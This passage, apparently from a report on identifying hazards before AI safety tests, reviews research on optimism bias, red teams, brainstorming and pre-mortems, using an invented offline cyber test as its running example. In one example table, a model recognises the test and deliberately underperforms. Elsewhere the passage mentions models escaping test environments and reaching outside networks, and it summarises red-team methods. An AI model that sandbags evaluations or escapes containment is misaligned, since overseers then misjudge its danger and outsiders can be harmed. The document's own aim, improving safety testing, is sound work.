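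The Polish experiment could also measure optimism rather than infer it, because four companies had previously built essentially the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' median estimates were less than half of that, and the group with more risks was further off.

Jørgensen offers several explanations. People tend to begin with the worst risk and work down. Of the 25 Polish developers asked for more risks, 15 rated their first one as high in severity, and only three gave their last one that rating. If people's overall sense of danger depends heavily on the last risk they thought of, a longer list would leave them less worried. They may also take the effort of finding another risk as evidence that few remain. Finally, working on risks may give people an illusion of control. In Ukraine, 74% of the group that did more risk work rated themselves good or very good at developing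 such a system, compared with 64% of the other group, although the two groups had rated their general competence about equally beforehand. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

The experiments have important limits. They were about working hours and project success, not accidents. Jørgensen chose simple systems so that extra thought was unlikely to turn up anything serious, and participants made their estimates immediately afterwards. A longer list that contains a grave new hazard should make people more cautious, as Jørgensen agrees. The Vietnamese and Polish groups with longer lists had also spent time thinking about earlier projects, so the number of risks wasn't the only difference.

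A manager who receives 40 hazards for the offline test shouldn't conclude from the number that the team is being careful. The last 20 may be trivial, and writing them may have left the team more confident that the test is safe. It is still worth asking developers to double their lists, but it is probably a mistake to ask them straight afterwards how safe the test is overall.

### What AI developers report

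There is less evidence on AI developers, and most of it is self-reported. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. The researchers generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that favours fast progress and publication. This suggests that they missed hazards more because they didn't look for them than because they considered and dismissed them. But these researchers were academics, and were interviewed before AI agents had broken out of test environments.

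By 2026, staff at AI companies were describing a reluctance to voice fears publicly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about their own technology, and that some had quit in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

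Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Researchers and other employees feared executives would put profits before safety, and staff at several companies thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The companies' official replies were calmer. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

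Company leaders have also expressed alarm in public, so this gap is narrower than it first looks. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead as writing in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether to release the models, keep them internal or stop training new ones.

These accounts also don't show that anyone left a hazard off a list. Coxon compares private conversations with press interviews, not with internal safety documents, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the accounts do show a motive for silence. Fortune (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Emmons and colleagues cite a similar problem among British cities competing for transport funds,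 where a city would probably lose if it were the only one to give unbiased figures.

### The case for trusting the builders

Developers may still notice hazards that outsiders miss, because they know the system best. An infrastructure engineer knows which firewall rule was a temporary fix, and an outsider may not know that the rule exists. Jørgensen's Polish experiment partly supports this. The developers listed integration with the client's existing databases among the most important risks, and it became a major cause of overruns when the four companies built the system. Even so, the developers underestimated the work by more than half.

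That is a reason to doubt the advice to leave a system's designers out of the session altogether, and also a reason not to let them rate their own hazards alone. Experience may matter less than people assume, even in naming risks. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that training in risk management and the way people search for information mattered more than experience.

Some AI developers also seem more pessimistic than the public. Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios argues that people like them should be listened to because they see models that the public doesn't. Critics reply that the companies are exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them.

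The critics' explanation fits badly with staff who resign or criticise their own executives. But even sincere alarm doesn't guarantee a good hazard list. Somebody can believe that AI may cause human extinction and still assume that a particular test has no internet connection. It is also probably easier to talk about the dangers of AI in general than to report that one's own team has misconfigured a network.

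### Which remedies are likely to work

The easiest remedy is to separate listing from rating. Jørgensen recommends that developers first estimate the work assuming no particular problems, then list the risks, add the expected effect of each, and finally add a margin for unidentified risks. Each additional risk can then only raise the estimate. Jørgensen had seen experienced managers work this way but hadn't yet tested whether it reduces optimism.

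For the offline test, the equivalent is that nobody deletes a hazard during the first session. In a later session, each hazard gets a separate rating from someone other than the person who proposed it. The team records its reason for dismissing any hazard, such as "too unlikely, because the firewall blocks it", so that a colleague can check it.

Past incidents can help with hazards that developers dismiss as too unlikely, but developers' own memories may not be enough. Jørgensen told the Vietnamese and Polish groups with longer lists to recall what had gone wrong in similar tasks, and they still gave lower estimates than the others. Written records that include other people's failures should work better, because developers can't explain them away as easily or forget the worst ones. However, Reeves and colleagues cite research in which relying on experience and old risk registers appeared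 to make identification worse because managers fell into a checklist mentality, which is another reason to hold the records back until developers have given their free answer.

Anonymous answers are meant to bring out hazards that people keep to themselves. They may also help in milder cases, where people unconsciously say what others want to hear. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a website about software research, describes a study by Jørgensen and Grimstad in which biases in work estimates grew as developers placed more emphasis on relationships and social context. The researchers suggest that a stronger tendency to give socially desirable answers may partly explain this.

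In a small team, anonymous answers are often easy to trace. If only one engineer manages the firewall, everyone knows who wrote that its rules are too loose. Someone outside the team could help by collecting answers from several test teams, asking the follow-up questions and removing identifying details. Even then, anonymity doesn't protect the project. The managers whom Kutsch and Hall interviewed worried about losing a contract, and an unsigned warning could have lost it just as easily.

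There is little evidence on how well these methods work. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, who considered the testing of methods for countering fear, self-interest and social pressure essentially unexplored. An AI company could run a useful test with little effort by asking a random half of its developers to sign their hazard lists and the other half to leave theirs unsigned, then comparing the number and severity of distinct hazards each group lists.

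Protection for people who speak up has to cover specific, inconvenient reports as well as general warnings. Hubinger and Marks warned publicly about extinction while holding senior posts at Anthropic, but a junior run operator who reports a faulty stop procedure the evening before a test is in a different position. A pre-mortem can make such a report easier by asking everyone to explain an imagined failure. The operator also needs to know that whoever receives the report can postpone the test, and that the delay won't count against either of them.

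## Brainstorming with red teams and people who did not build the system

One way around a team's reluctance to find fault with its own system is to ask people who didn't build it. They have no stake in the launch date, and if they operate similar systems, they know things that the design documents leave out. The best argument for asking them with very little structure comes from air traffic safety. *Guidelines for the identification of hazards* (de Jong, 2004) explains how to run a hazard brainstorm. De Jong, who worked at NLR, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, wrote it for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. EUROCONTROL already had a systematic method but thought that it missed certain hazards.

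### Hazards that a list of failures doesn't lead to

In the existing functional method, analysts listed what the system was supposed to do, asked how each function could fail or degrade, and worked out how each failure would affect safety. De Jong calls a hazard "functionally unimaginable" if it is hard or impossible to find this way. The name is a little misleading, because a pilot might easily imagine such a hazard.

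Some of these hazards arise when nothing has failed. Air traffic controllers might rely too much on an alerting system because it works well, or a function that helps in most situations might distract people in others. Pilots can misunderstand the traffic around them even when all the equipment is working. The list of functions may also be incomplete, since people notice some functions only after those functions fail.

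De Jong's main example is a large airport that was building a new runway far from its gates. To keep taxiing times short, planners considered taxiways that crossed another runway in use. Their design included a system to warn the controller when an aircraft or vehicle was about to enter that runway at the wrong moment. Two brainstorms and a search of hazard and incident databases produced about 100 hazards. A functional analysis would certainly have found the obvious ones, such as a warning that comes too late.

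Other hazards were more surprising. After one aircraft takes off, the next has to wait a set time for the turbulence to settle, and the end of that wait can prompt its pilot to take off without permission. Another pilot might get lost among the taxiways and enter the runway without meaning to. In the risk assessment that followed, the largest risks came from hazards like these, and even a perfect alerting system and a perfect controller would hardly have reduced them. A later design had fewer crossings, simpler taxiways and no alerting system.

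A team that had studied only the functions might have spent its effort on improving the alerts. But this is a single case, chosen by the organisation that developed the brainstorming method, and the brainstorm didn't show how much each hazard mattered. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016) describes a similar runway-crossing design. Early assessments with fault trees and event trees found that the alerting system had a significant benefit. Only a computer simulation of the people, equipment and timing showed that the benefit was small. In most cases where the controller could have warned a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the problem and begun to solve it.

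NLR has collected the hazards from its safety studies since 1995. *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis* (Blom, Stroeve and Bosse, 2013) reports more than 4,000 entries in the collection, mostly from brainstorms with pilots, controllers and other experts. After researchers removed duplicates and details of particular airports, 525 hazards remained.

In *Studying hazards for resilience modelling in ATM*, Stroeve, Everdij and Blom sort 124 of the 525 hazards under pilot performance and 110 under controller performance, 45% in total. These include pilots confirming something without checking it, and controllers getting so used to a new system that they can hardly work without it. A list of technical functions seems unlikely to lead to such hazards. However, neither paper compares the 525 hazards with the results of a functional analysis, so the claim that brainstorms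 find different hazards is supported only by examples.

The counts also depend on De Jong's broad definition of a hazard, which covers anything that might harm safety, including anything that makes a dangerous situation harder to resolve. Leveson and Thomas would probably class many of the 525 as causes rather than hazards.

### How a session runs

De Jong's standard group has four to six people: a controller, a pilot, a moderator, a note-taker and, where needed, a safety analyst and an expert on the operation. One person can fill two of the supporting roles. The session takes a morning:

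1. The organisers introduce everyone, explain the operation in about 20 minutes and spend another 10 on the rules.
2. The group brainstorms for four rounds of half an hour, with ten-minute breaks between them.
3. Within a few days, the note-taker sends everyone the numbered list and asks for corrections and additions.

The rules are to name as many hazards as possible and not to criticise or analyse them. Analysing one hazard can take longer than the whole session. Some experts mention a hazard only if they think the risk is significant, which slows the group down and relies on quick judgements that de Jong considers unreliable. In this view, a list of 100 hazards with five badly worded ones is better than a list of 20 perfect ones.

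The moderator prepares by collecting hazards from databases, accident reports and a small trial brainstorm, but doesn't read them out. If the group gets stuck on one subject, the moderator names a neglected category, such as conflicts between taxiing aircraft and vehicles, and lets the participants think of the hazards. This fits the experiment in which business students who saw sample objectives then missed more of their own.

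Afterwards, the group's hazards can be checked against the prepared ones. If the group didn't come up with most of the prepared hazards, another session may be necessary. If it added no others, the moderator probably steered too much. At least half the hazards usually concern people, so a much lower share suggests that the group concentrated on the technology.

Participants name fewer hazards as a round goes on and start to think they have named nearly all of them. De Jong believes they are stuck on certain types of hazard, and reports that a short break restores the original rate. Organisers have sometimes promised a bottle of wine for the most creative hazard and another for the last one.

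De Jong based these guidelines on NLR's experience and on psychological research about brainstorming, not on a trial of hazard sessions, and did not propose them as a replacement for the functional method. *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards*, part of EUROCONTROL's guidance, lists three ways to find hazards: applying key words to each function, applying a list of external events to each function, and brainstorming about an abnormal scenario to find functionally unimaginable hazards.

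### Why groups lose ideas

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments that tested this. The experiments compared "nominal groups" with groups that talked together. In a nominal group, the same number of people worked alone, and researchers merged their lists, counting each idea once. The nominal groups did better in 18 experiments, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. In the earliest experiment, nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups in 12 minutes.

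Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. One possible reason was free riding, where people leave the work to others. In an experiment with 48 schoolboys, those who expected to be assessed individually produced more ideas, but groups still did much worse than individuals. Fear of being judged reduced the output of people working alone, but a further experiment gave little sign that it explained the difference between groups and individuals. Most of the loss came from production blocking, where only one person can speak at a time.

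Groups usually run out of ideas well before they run out of time, so it isn't obvious why taking turns should do so much damage. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people forget an idea while they wait, or drop it because it seems less relevant by the time they can speak. Listening to others may also interrupt their own thinking. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx investigated this possibility in *Production blocking and idea generation* by imposing similar delays on people working alone at computers. In a hazard session, dropped ideas are probably the biggest concern, because an unusual hazard is easy to dismiss as off topic after three other people have spoken.

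When people write silently, they don't have to wait their turn to speak. For larger groups, de Jong suggests having people write alone for five or ten minutes at the start of each part of the session, or splitting them into pairs. In brainwriting, each person writes a hazard on a sheet and passes it to the left, until the sheet has four hazards. *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024) cites research in which brainwriting often produced more good ideas than face-to-face brainstorming.

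*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends a version that uses a language model. People first develop ideas privately with the model, then submit them to an anonymous pool before discussing them. The model removes clues to who wrote what and groups near-duplicates. This might also help people who are afraid to speak up, but it is a proposal based on older research. A model could easily merge two hazards that only sound alike, so it would be wise to keep the original entries.

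Stroebe and Diehl concluded in a later review that even the best remedies for group brainstorming had only raised members' output to what they would have produced alone. The evidence on the quality of ideas is less consistent than the evidence on quantity, but there is no clear advantage for groups there either.

The best argument for a meeting is that a controller and a pilot, unlike schoolboys discussing a social issue, know different parts of the same operation. A pilot's remark about the cockpit might lead the controller to a hazard neither would have thought of alone. This is plausible but untested for hazards. De Jong's group also works more like a pair than its size suggests, because the other members mainly support the two people who supply the hazards.

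### Who should supply the hazards

De Jong insists that the controller and the pilot must not have helped to develop the operation. People who did are generally unable to argue against it, another instance of optimism bias, and the session loses energy when they serve as hazard-finders. A participant's superior can have a similar effect, and the project leader should not attend either. No experiment has compared sessions with and without developers, so the rule is based on NLR's experience.

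The rule still allows some developers in the room. An expert on the operation can explain it, answer questions and take notes, so the group can draw on a developer's knowledge of the details.

Documents can't fully replace people who do the work. Stroeve and colleagues asked five controllers and two pilots how they deal with hazards, and found that many hazards had no written procedure. The controllers and pilots relied on training, experience and their sense of what was normal.

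Some evidence suggests that the most experienced people do not necessarily make the best participants. *Construction Risk Identification*, by Maytorena, Winch and Kiely, describes interviews with 51 construction managers from four British firms and analyses 45 of them. Each manager read a short description of a real building project, imagined taking it over at short notice and asked the interviewer for information to identify its main risks. The project's former manager helped to rate the potential impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Each interviewee's score was the number of risks they identified, weighted by impact.

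Managers with more experience did not score noticeably better. The correlation between the score and years in a management role was −0.19, which is not statistically significant. With 45 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.11, so a large benefit from experience is unlikely but a small one is possible. All the managers had at least two years of experience, so the study can't show how a complete novice would do.

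Graduates did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.32), as did managers who followed up on each answer with a related question instead of moving to a new topic (0.31). These associations are modest and may not be causal. Maytorena and colleagues also saw signs that more experienced managers tended to work from a mental checklist and pay less attention to the project in front of them.

Emmons and colleagues appear to cite the later journal article, *The Influence of Experience and Information Search Styles on Project Risk Identification* (Maytorena, Winch and colleagues, 2007), for the value of risk-management training. In the conference paper, such training was not significantly associated with the score, so its value is less certain than that of asking follow-up questions.

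An AI company could therefore choose outsiders who are good at asking questions and give them time to question the developers before the first round. A 20-minute overview is probably too short. It may also help to describe a particular run on a particular night. *Judgment and Decision Making in Managing IT Project Risks* reports experiments in which IT project managers identified more risks when they thought about a project in concrete terms.

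### Free and directed red teams

AI companies already employ outsiders in red teams to find faults in their systems. Red teamers usually try to make a finished model produce harmful output, whereas a hazard session can take place before there is a working system. Someone also has to work out which hazards the red team's results reveal, because a thousand successful attacks may all point to the same one. But the organisers of both have to choose between letting people explore freely and telling them where to look.

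In *STAR*, an early comparison at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave each red teamer instructions with up to five parts, most of them drawn at random. They thought that free exploration leads people to familiar or easy weaknesses. The instructions specified which rule to try to make the model break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. The fifth part was to choose a topic of their own before starting. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

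To judge coverage, the researchers sorted samples of these conversations into 20 themes. They did the same with conversations from two earlier red-team exercises that had less specific instructions, one from Anthropic and one from the hacker conference DEF CON, and with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The percentages below are based on their counts.

| Conversations | Share in the three largest themes | Share about advice and recommendations |
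|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red team | 52% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON red team | 43% | 0.4% |
| STAR red team | 56% | 1.3% |
| Flagged by users | 55% | 30% |

Weidinger and colleagues concluded from a map of the conversations that theirs were well spread out, though they were slightly more concentrated by theme than the others. This is unsurprising, since many of the instructions concerned hate speech and stereotypes, and the largest themes were bias against women, racism and medical topics. Assigning topics seems to be a good way to cover areas that somebody has already thought of.

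The last column is more worrying because advice was the most common theme among the conversations that users flagged, yet all three red teams almost ignored it. Users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than dangerous, and the exercises differed in their models and participants. Still, neither free exploration nor detailed instructions led the red teams to test advice much.

Weidinger and colleagues also handled disagreement carefully. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and rated the conversation too, and the researchers kept all three ratings. For attacks on a demographic group, they normally chose raters from that group, while medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. A hazard team could use the same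 procedure when people disagree about whether an entry is a real hazard, and the recorded reasons would be useful later.

*STAR* tested a chatbot, and its parameters would be little use for a model that acts through tools, but the idea of drawing assignments at random still applies. For the offline test, an organiser could combine a role, a stage of the run and a part of the design. One participant might consider the stop procedure, midway through a run, from the position of a company that has never heard of the test. It seems sensible to run the first round without assignments and introduce them later, when people start to repeat themselves.

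### The offline test

Suppose the company invites two people who had no part in designing the offline test. One runs tests for another team, and the other works nights in the company's security office, watching the network for signs of a break-in. The test designer explains the test, takes their questions and then takes notes on what they say. As before, the answers are invented.

After writing alone for ten minutes, the two guests read out mostly the same hazards the infrastructure engineer had named. In the second round, the moderator asks what could go wrong involving colleagues who have no role in the test. The night worker mentions that the security office has muted all alarms from the test machines. Cybersecurity tests look like attacks, so the machines used to set off alarms several times a night, all of them false. The test designer starts to explain that the run operator would notice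 a real attack anyway, and the moderator asks to leave that for later.

The new entry reads, "An attack on outsiders can continue after it has triggered an alarm." No part has failed, since the alarms work and the security office had a good reason to mute them. An engineer reviewing the task instructions, the network connection, the tools and the stop procedure would have no reason to ask about the security office, because it isn't in the design. De Jong would count the muted alarms as a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas would probably count them as a cause. Either way, the company can ask the security office to turn the alarms back on for any traffic that leaves the test environment.

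## Pre-mortems, which ask why an assumed failure happened

A pre-mortem is meant to get developers to criticise their own system as frankly as outsiders, who can speak freely because they didn't build it. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argues that many projects fail because people who have doubts during planning are reluctant to voice them.

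### How a session runs

Klein's procedure has five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
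5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States have used the method since shortly after Klein's article came out. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, adds practical detail. The facilitator describes the failure vividly, with lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street. The team then writes in silence, which can take 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of them are writing at once. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

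At Savannah River, the team then works out responses to the risks together, and members can mark the three that worry them most. If the aim is a hazard list, it is better to do the marking another day, since listing and rating should be separate in any session. Collecting the sheets at the end also makes sense, because people can skip an item when they read aloud.

### Two reasons why it might work

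The first way pre-mortems are supposed to work is by treating the failure as certain. A developer asked "What could go wrong?" can reasonably predict that nothing much will, but one asked "What went wrong?" has only to explain the failure. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes it as a shift from thinking about something that could happen to tracing the causes of something that did. In a hazard session, it should help people list hazards they would otherwise leave out as too unlikely, because the leader has already said that something unlikely happened.

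Second, a pre-mortem makes criticism socially safe. Someone who finds a flaw in an ordinary planning meeting may look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem finding flaws is the task. McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organisation MITRE, remembers a session that Klein led about twenty years earlier. McDermott, then a new graduate, felt pressure to say something insightful to justify being there. The wish to look competent gave McDermott a reason to speak, whereas it kept some of Kutsch and Hall's project managers quiet about risks.

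Klein's cases mostly illustrate this second mechanism. One team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results they needed quickly. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, an executive attributed a research project's imagined failure to a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

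In both cases, somebody in the room already knew the answer. But Klein chose the cases, and they compare a pre-mortem with a meeting, not with a written open question. Asking people to write down answers to "What could go wrong?" might also have revealed the problem with the laptops. The method also doesn't hide who said what, so a run operator who expects punishment for delaying a test can still write down something harmless.

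### The 30% claim

*Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, did not test pre-mortems, but it is the source of the common claim that they find 30% more risks. The paper came out 18 years before Klein's article.

*The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that the 1989 paper found people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein's article states that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

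The word "correctly" makes a large difference. Suppose one group gives ten reasons why a test might fail and another gives 13 reasons why it did fail. The second group has given 30% more reasons, even if the extra three are far-fetched or restate the other ten. To show a 30% increase in correct reasons, someone would have to find out which reasons were right.

Later writers took the claim further. EFCOG, which reprints Klein's article, says studies found that pre-mortems increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) tells designers of machine-learning systems that the method can increase their ability to identify "the reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), the documentation for a pre-mortem routine that AI agents can run, more accurately describes the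 figure as a measure of the number of reasons and warns against quoting it as "30% better decisions".

Even if we only count items, a 30% increase isn't obviously more than methods that take less effort can achieve. Business students lengthened their lists of objectives by more than 40% after a warning that most people miss over half of them. The tasks were too different to show which method works better, but a pre-mortem may not add another 30% if a developer has already answered an open question and heard that warning.

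### Lower confidence

The best-known direct test of the method measured confidence in a plan rather than hazards identified. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions were a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, and a control. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. The researchers attributed this both to assuming that failure was certain and to focusing on the reasons for it.

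Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been too confident, and the experiment can't show whether they were, because nobody carried out the plan.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), a small follow-up, used a scenario closer to the offline test. It gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which was to make everyone change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (d = 0.81). A second experiment with 43 students found no detectable difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in groups, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a modest one.

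Jørgensen found that software developers who listed more risks became, if anything, more confident. That seems to conflict with these results, but the studies made different comparisons. Jørgensen compared shorter with longer risk lists, while the pre-mortem experiments compared an assumed failure with other exercises. The students also judged somebody else's plan, whereas Jørgensen's developers estimated their own work.

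One result of the flu experiment is also consistent with Jørgensen's findings. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Part of this rise may be a recovery from a lower starting point. But a team that ends a pre-mortem with a list of safeguards nobody has built yet may feel better about a test than it should, which makes this a bad time to decide whether to start the test.

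### Which causes people choose

People who assume their own failure may also choose explanations that flatter them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, which Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine an outcome.

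The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more often than their own skill or effort. The exercises did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

The participants were individuals thinking about games and personal goals, so the bias may be weaker in a team whose members know each other's work. It could even be useful in projects like Emmons's space missions, whose risk lists neglected budget cuts and other outside causes. In the offline test, however, it could lead the team to list unpredictable models and unreliable cloud providers but nothing about its own checks. After the first round, the facilitator could ask, "What did we do, or fail to do, that let this happen?"

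### Experiments that judged the risks

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) reports the most relevant experiment for hazard identification, which involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. The researchers randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to take a torpedo that had only a contact fuse and add a proximity fuse, which sets the torpedo off when it comes close to its target.

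A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. Because the scenario came from a real case, the panel could also check whether teams had found the "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original project had missed.

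According to Collins's summary, the pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes and were better at finding the black swans. This is much better evidence than the 30% figure, because independent experts judged the answers and part of the standard came from real events. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), the dissertation on the same work, reports in its abstract that the pre-mortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

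The panel scored teams rather than individuals, so the 101 participants, in teams of four to six, made a sample of only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. The scoring also favoured originality, so a plausible but obvious hazard, such as an open network connection, might not count as a quality risk, even though a safety list has to include it.

It is also unclear which part of the method is responsible for the results. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, which should by itself avoid much of the loss that Diehl and Stroebe found when group members had to take turns. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, the silent writing could explain the difference between the techniques, rather than the assumed failure. A fairer test would have every team write silently and change only the question, from "What could go wrong?" to "What went wrong?"

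There is similar evidence from auditing. In *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009), 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms looked for ways a client might commit fraud. Dickinson reports that the auditors identified more risks, and risks of higher quality, with a pre-mortem than with brainstorming. Fraud is a reasonable stand-in for some AI hazards, since identifying either requires imagining how a capable agent could get round the controls.

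### What happens after the session

EFCOG reviewed 39 routine pre-mortems at Savannah River. The sessions took about three hours and yielded 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, ranging from 11 to 60. EFCOG concludes that the technique elicits risks far more efficiently than others, but the review has no comparison group and gives no figures for any other technique used on its own.

Its records show that 313 of the 425 risks (74%) in the projects' final registers came from pre-mortems. The pre-mortems missed the other 26%, which the teams found later when they reviewed each project activity in turn. By then the teams knew more, and they often had lists of topics to guide them. The later risks were about as serious as the earlier ones. The 74% figure overstates what the pre-mortem adds, because the pre-mortem came first and was credited with risks that any method would have found.

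The number of entries also shrank between the sessions and the registers. EFCOG graded the risks of 19 projects. If the 313 risks came from those projects, each pre-mortem added about 16 risks to its register on average, about half the 34 that an average project session produced. The teams probably merged or dropped the rest.

Teams that find a problem don't always change their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. The teams' pre-mortems produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were about games being too complex, but few teams simplified their designs. Product on Purpose therefore requires teams to give each main cause a warning sign, a remedy, a person responsible and a condition for stopping. For the offline test, the warning sign could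 be any traffic to an unknown address, and the condition for stopping could be a single such connection.

Dickinson suggests a second pre-mortem halfway through a project, when teams tend to notice how little time is left and become more open to changing how they work. The evidence for this is mostly research on teams in general and feedback from 14 business students. Still, it is an easy precaution for a test that runs for months, since people open connections for maintenance and mute alarms during that time.

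### Pre-mortems with a language model

A developer can also ask a language model to explain the assumed failure. *Adaptive Planning* (Veinott and Lehman, 2024) compared students' reasons why a plan would fail with GPT-4's evaluation of the same plan. This qualitative case study covered only one plan, so it can't show whether people or models find more hazards. Product on Purpose acknowledges that all its evidence for the method comes from human participants.

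The social mechanism doesn't obviously carry over to a model, which has no manager or colleagues to offend. A model also can't report an undocumented temporary firewall rule. It could help by suggesting several failures for the team to explain, or by adding causes after everyone has handed in their sheet.

### Choosing the failure in the offline test

Suppose the leader of the offline test says, "Three months from now, our test has damaged an outside organisation. Why?" The damage is a loss, and most of the answers will be causal factors. The team still has to trace these back to hazards before comparing its list with other lists.

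The wording of the assumed failure affects which causes people find. Dellanna, in *The Birthday Cake Exercise for Premortems*, describes a workshop in which participants imagined that a birthday party had gone badly and said what could have gone wrong with the cake. One suggested that Dellanna's mother had an allergic reaction. A group that tries to explain the allergy will think only about ingredients. If it starts from "she got sick from eating the cake", it can also think of poor refrigeration or contamination.

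"The model got through the firewall" would be too narrow in the same way, because the session would become a review of the firewall. "The test went badly" is probably too broad, because the infrastructure engineer who first thought of crashed machines and lost results would explain lost results again. A good announcement specifies who was harmed and leaves open how it happened.

But any single failure leaves out hazards that lead to other losses, which is why the team should try several. These announcements and answers are invented:

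| Assumed failure | Answers |
|---|---|
| Our test has damaged an outside organisation. | The test designer and the infrastructure team each thought the other had checked the connection. A fictional target had the same name as a real company. |
| We released the model because it did badly in our test, and criminals now use it for attacks. | One of its tools was broken throughout. The model recognised the test and didn't try. |
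| Somebody has used our test machines to break into our own company. | Attack programs that the model wrote were still on a shared disk. A password for the machines also worked elsewhere. |

The first answer is the cause that the engineer's five category headings had missed. The engineer had already listed the hazard that the model can send commands outside the test environment, but the team now knows what to fix. The second row adds a new hazard, which is that the test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Nobody would have found this hazard by explaining why a stranger's server was damaged.

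A team can choose which failures to explain by adapting a MITRE version of the pre-mortem, in which people first describe complete failure in vivid detail without discussing its causes. The leader can collect these descriptions, pick three or four with different victims, and give people ten minutes to write silently about the causes of each. If time is short, half the team can explain one failure while the other half explains another.

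## HAZOP, which applies guide words to each part of a design

A HAZOP team uses the same short list of guide words to question every part of the design, whereas a pre-mortem covers only the failures that its leader announces.

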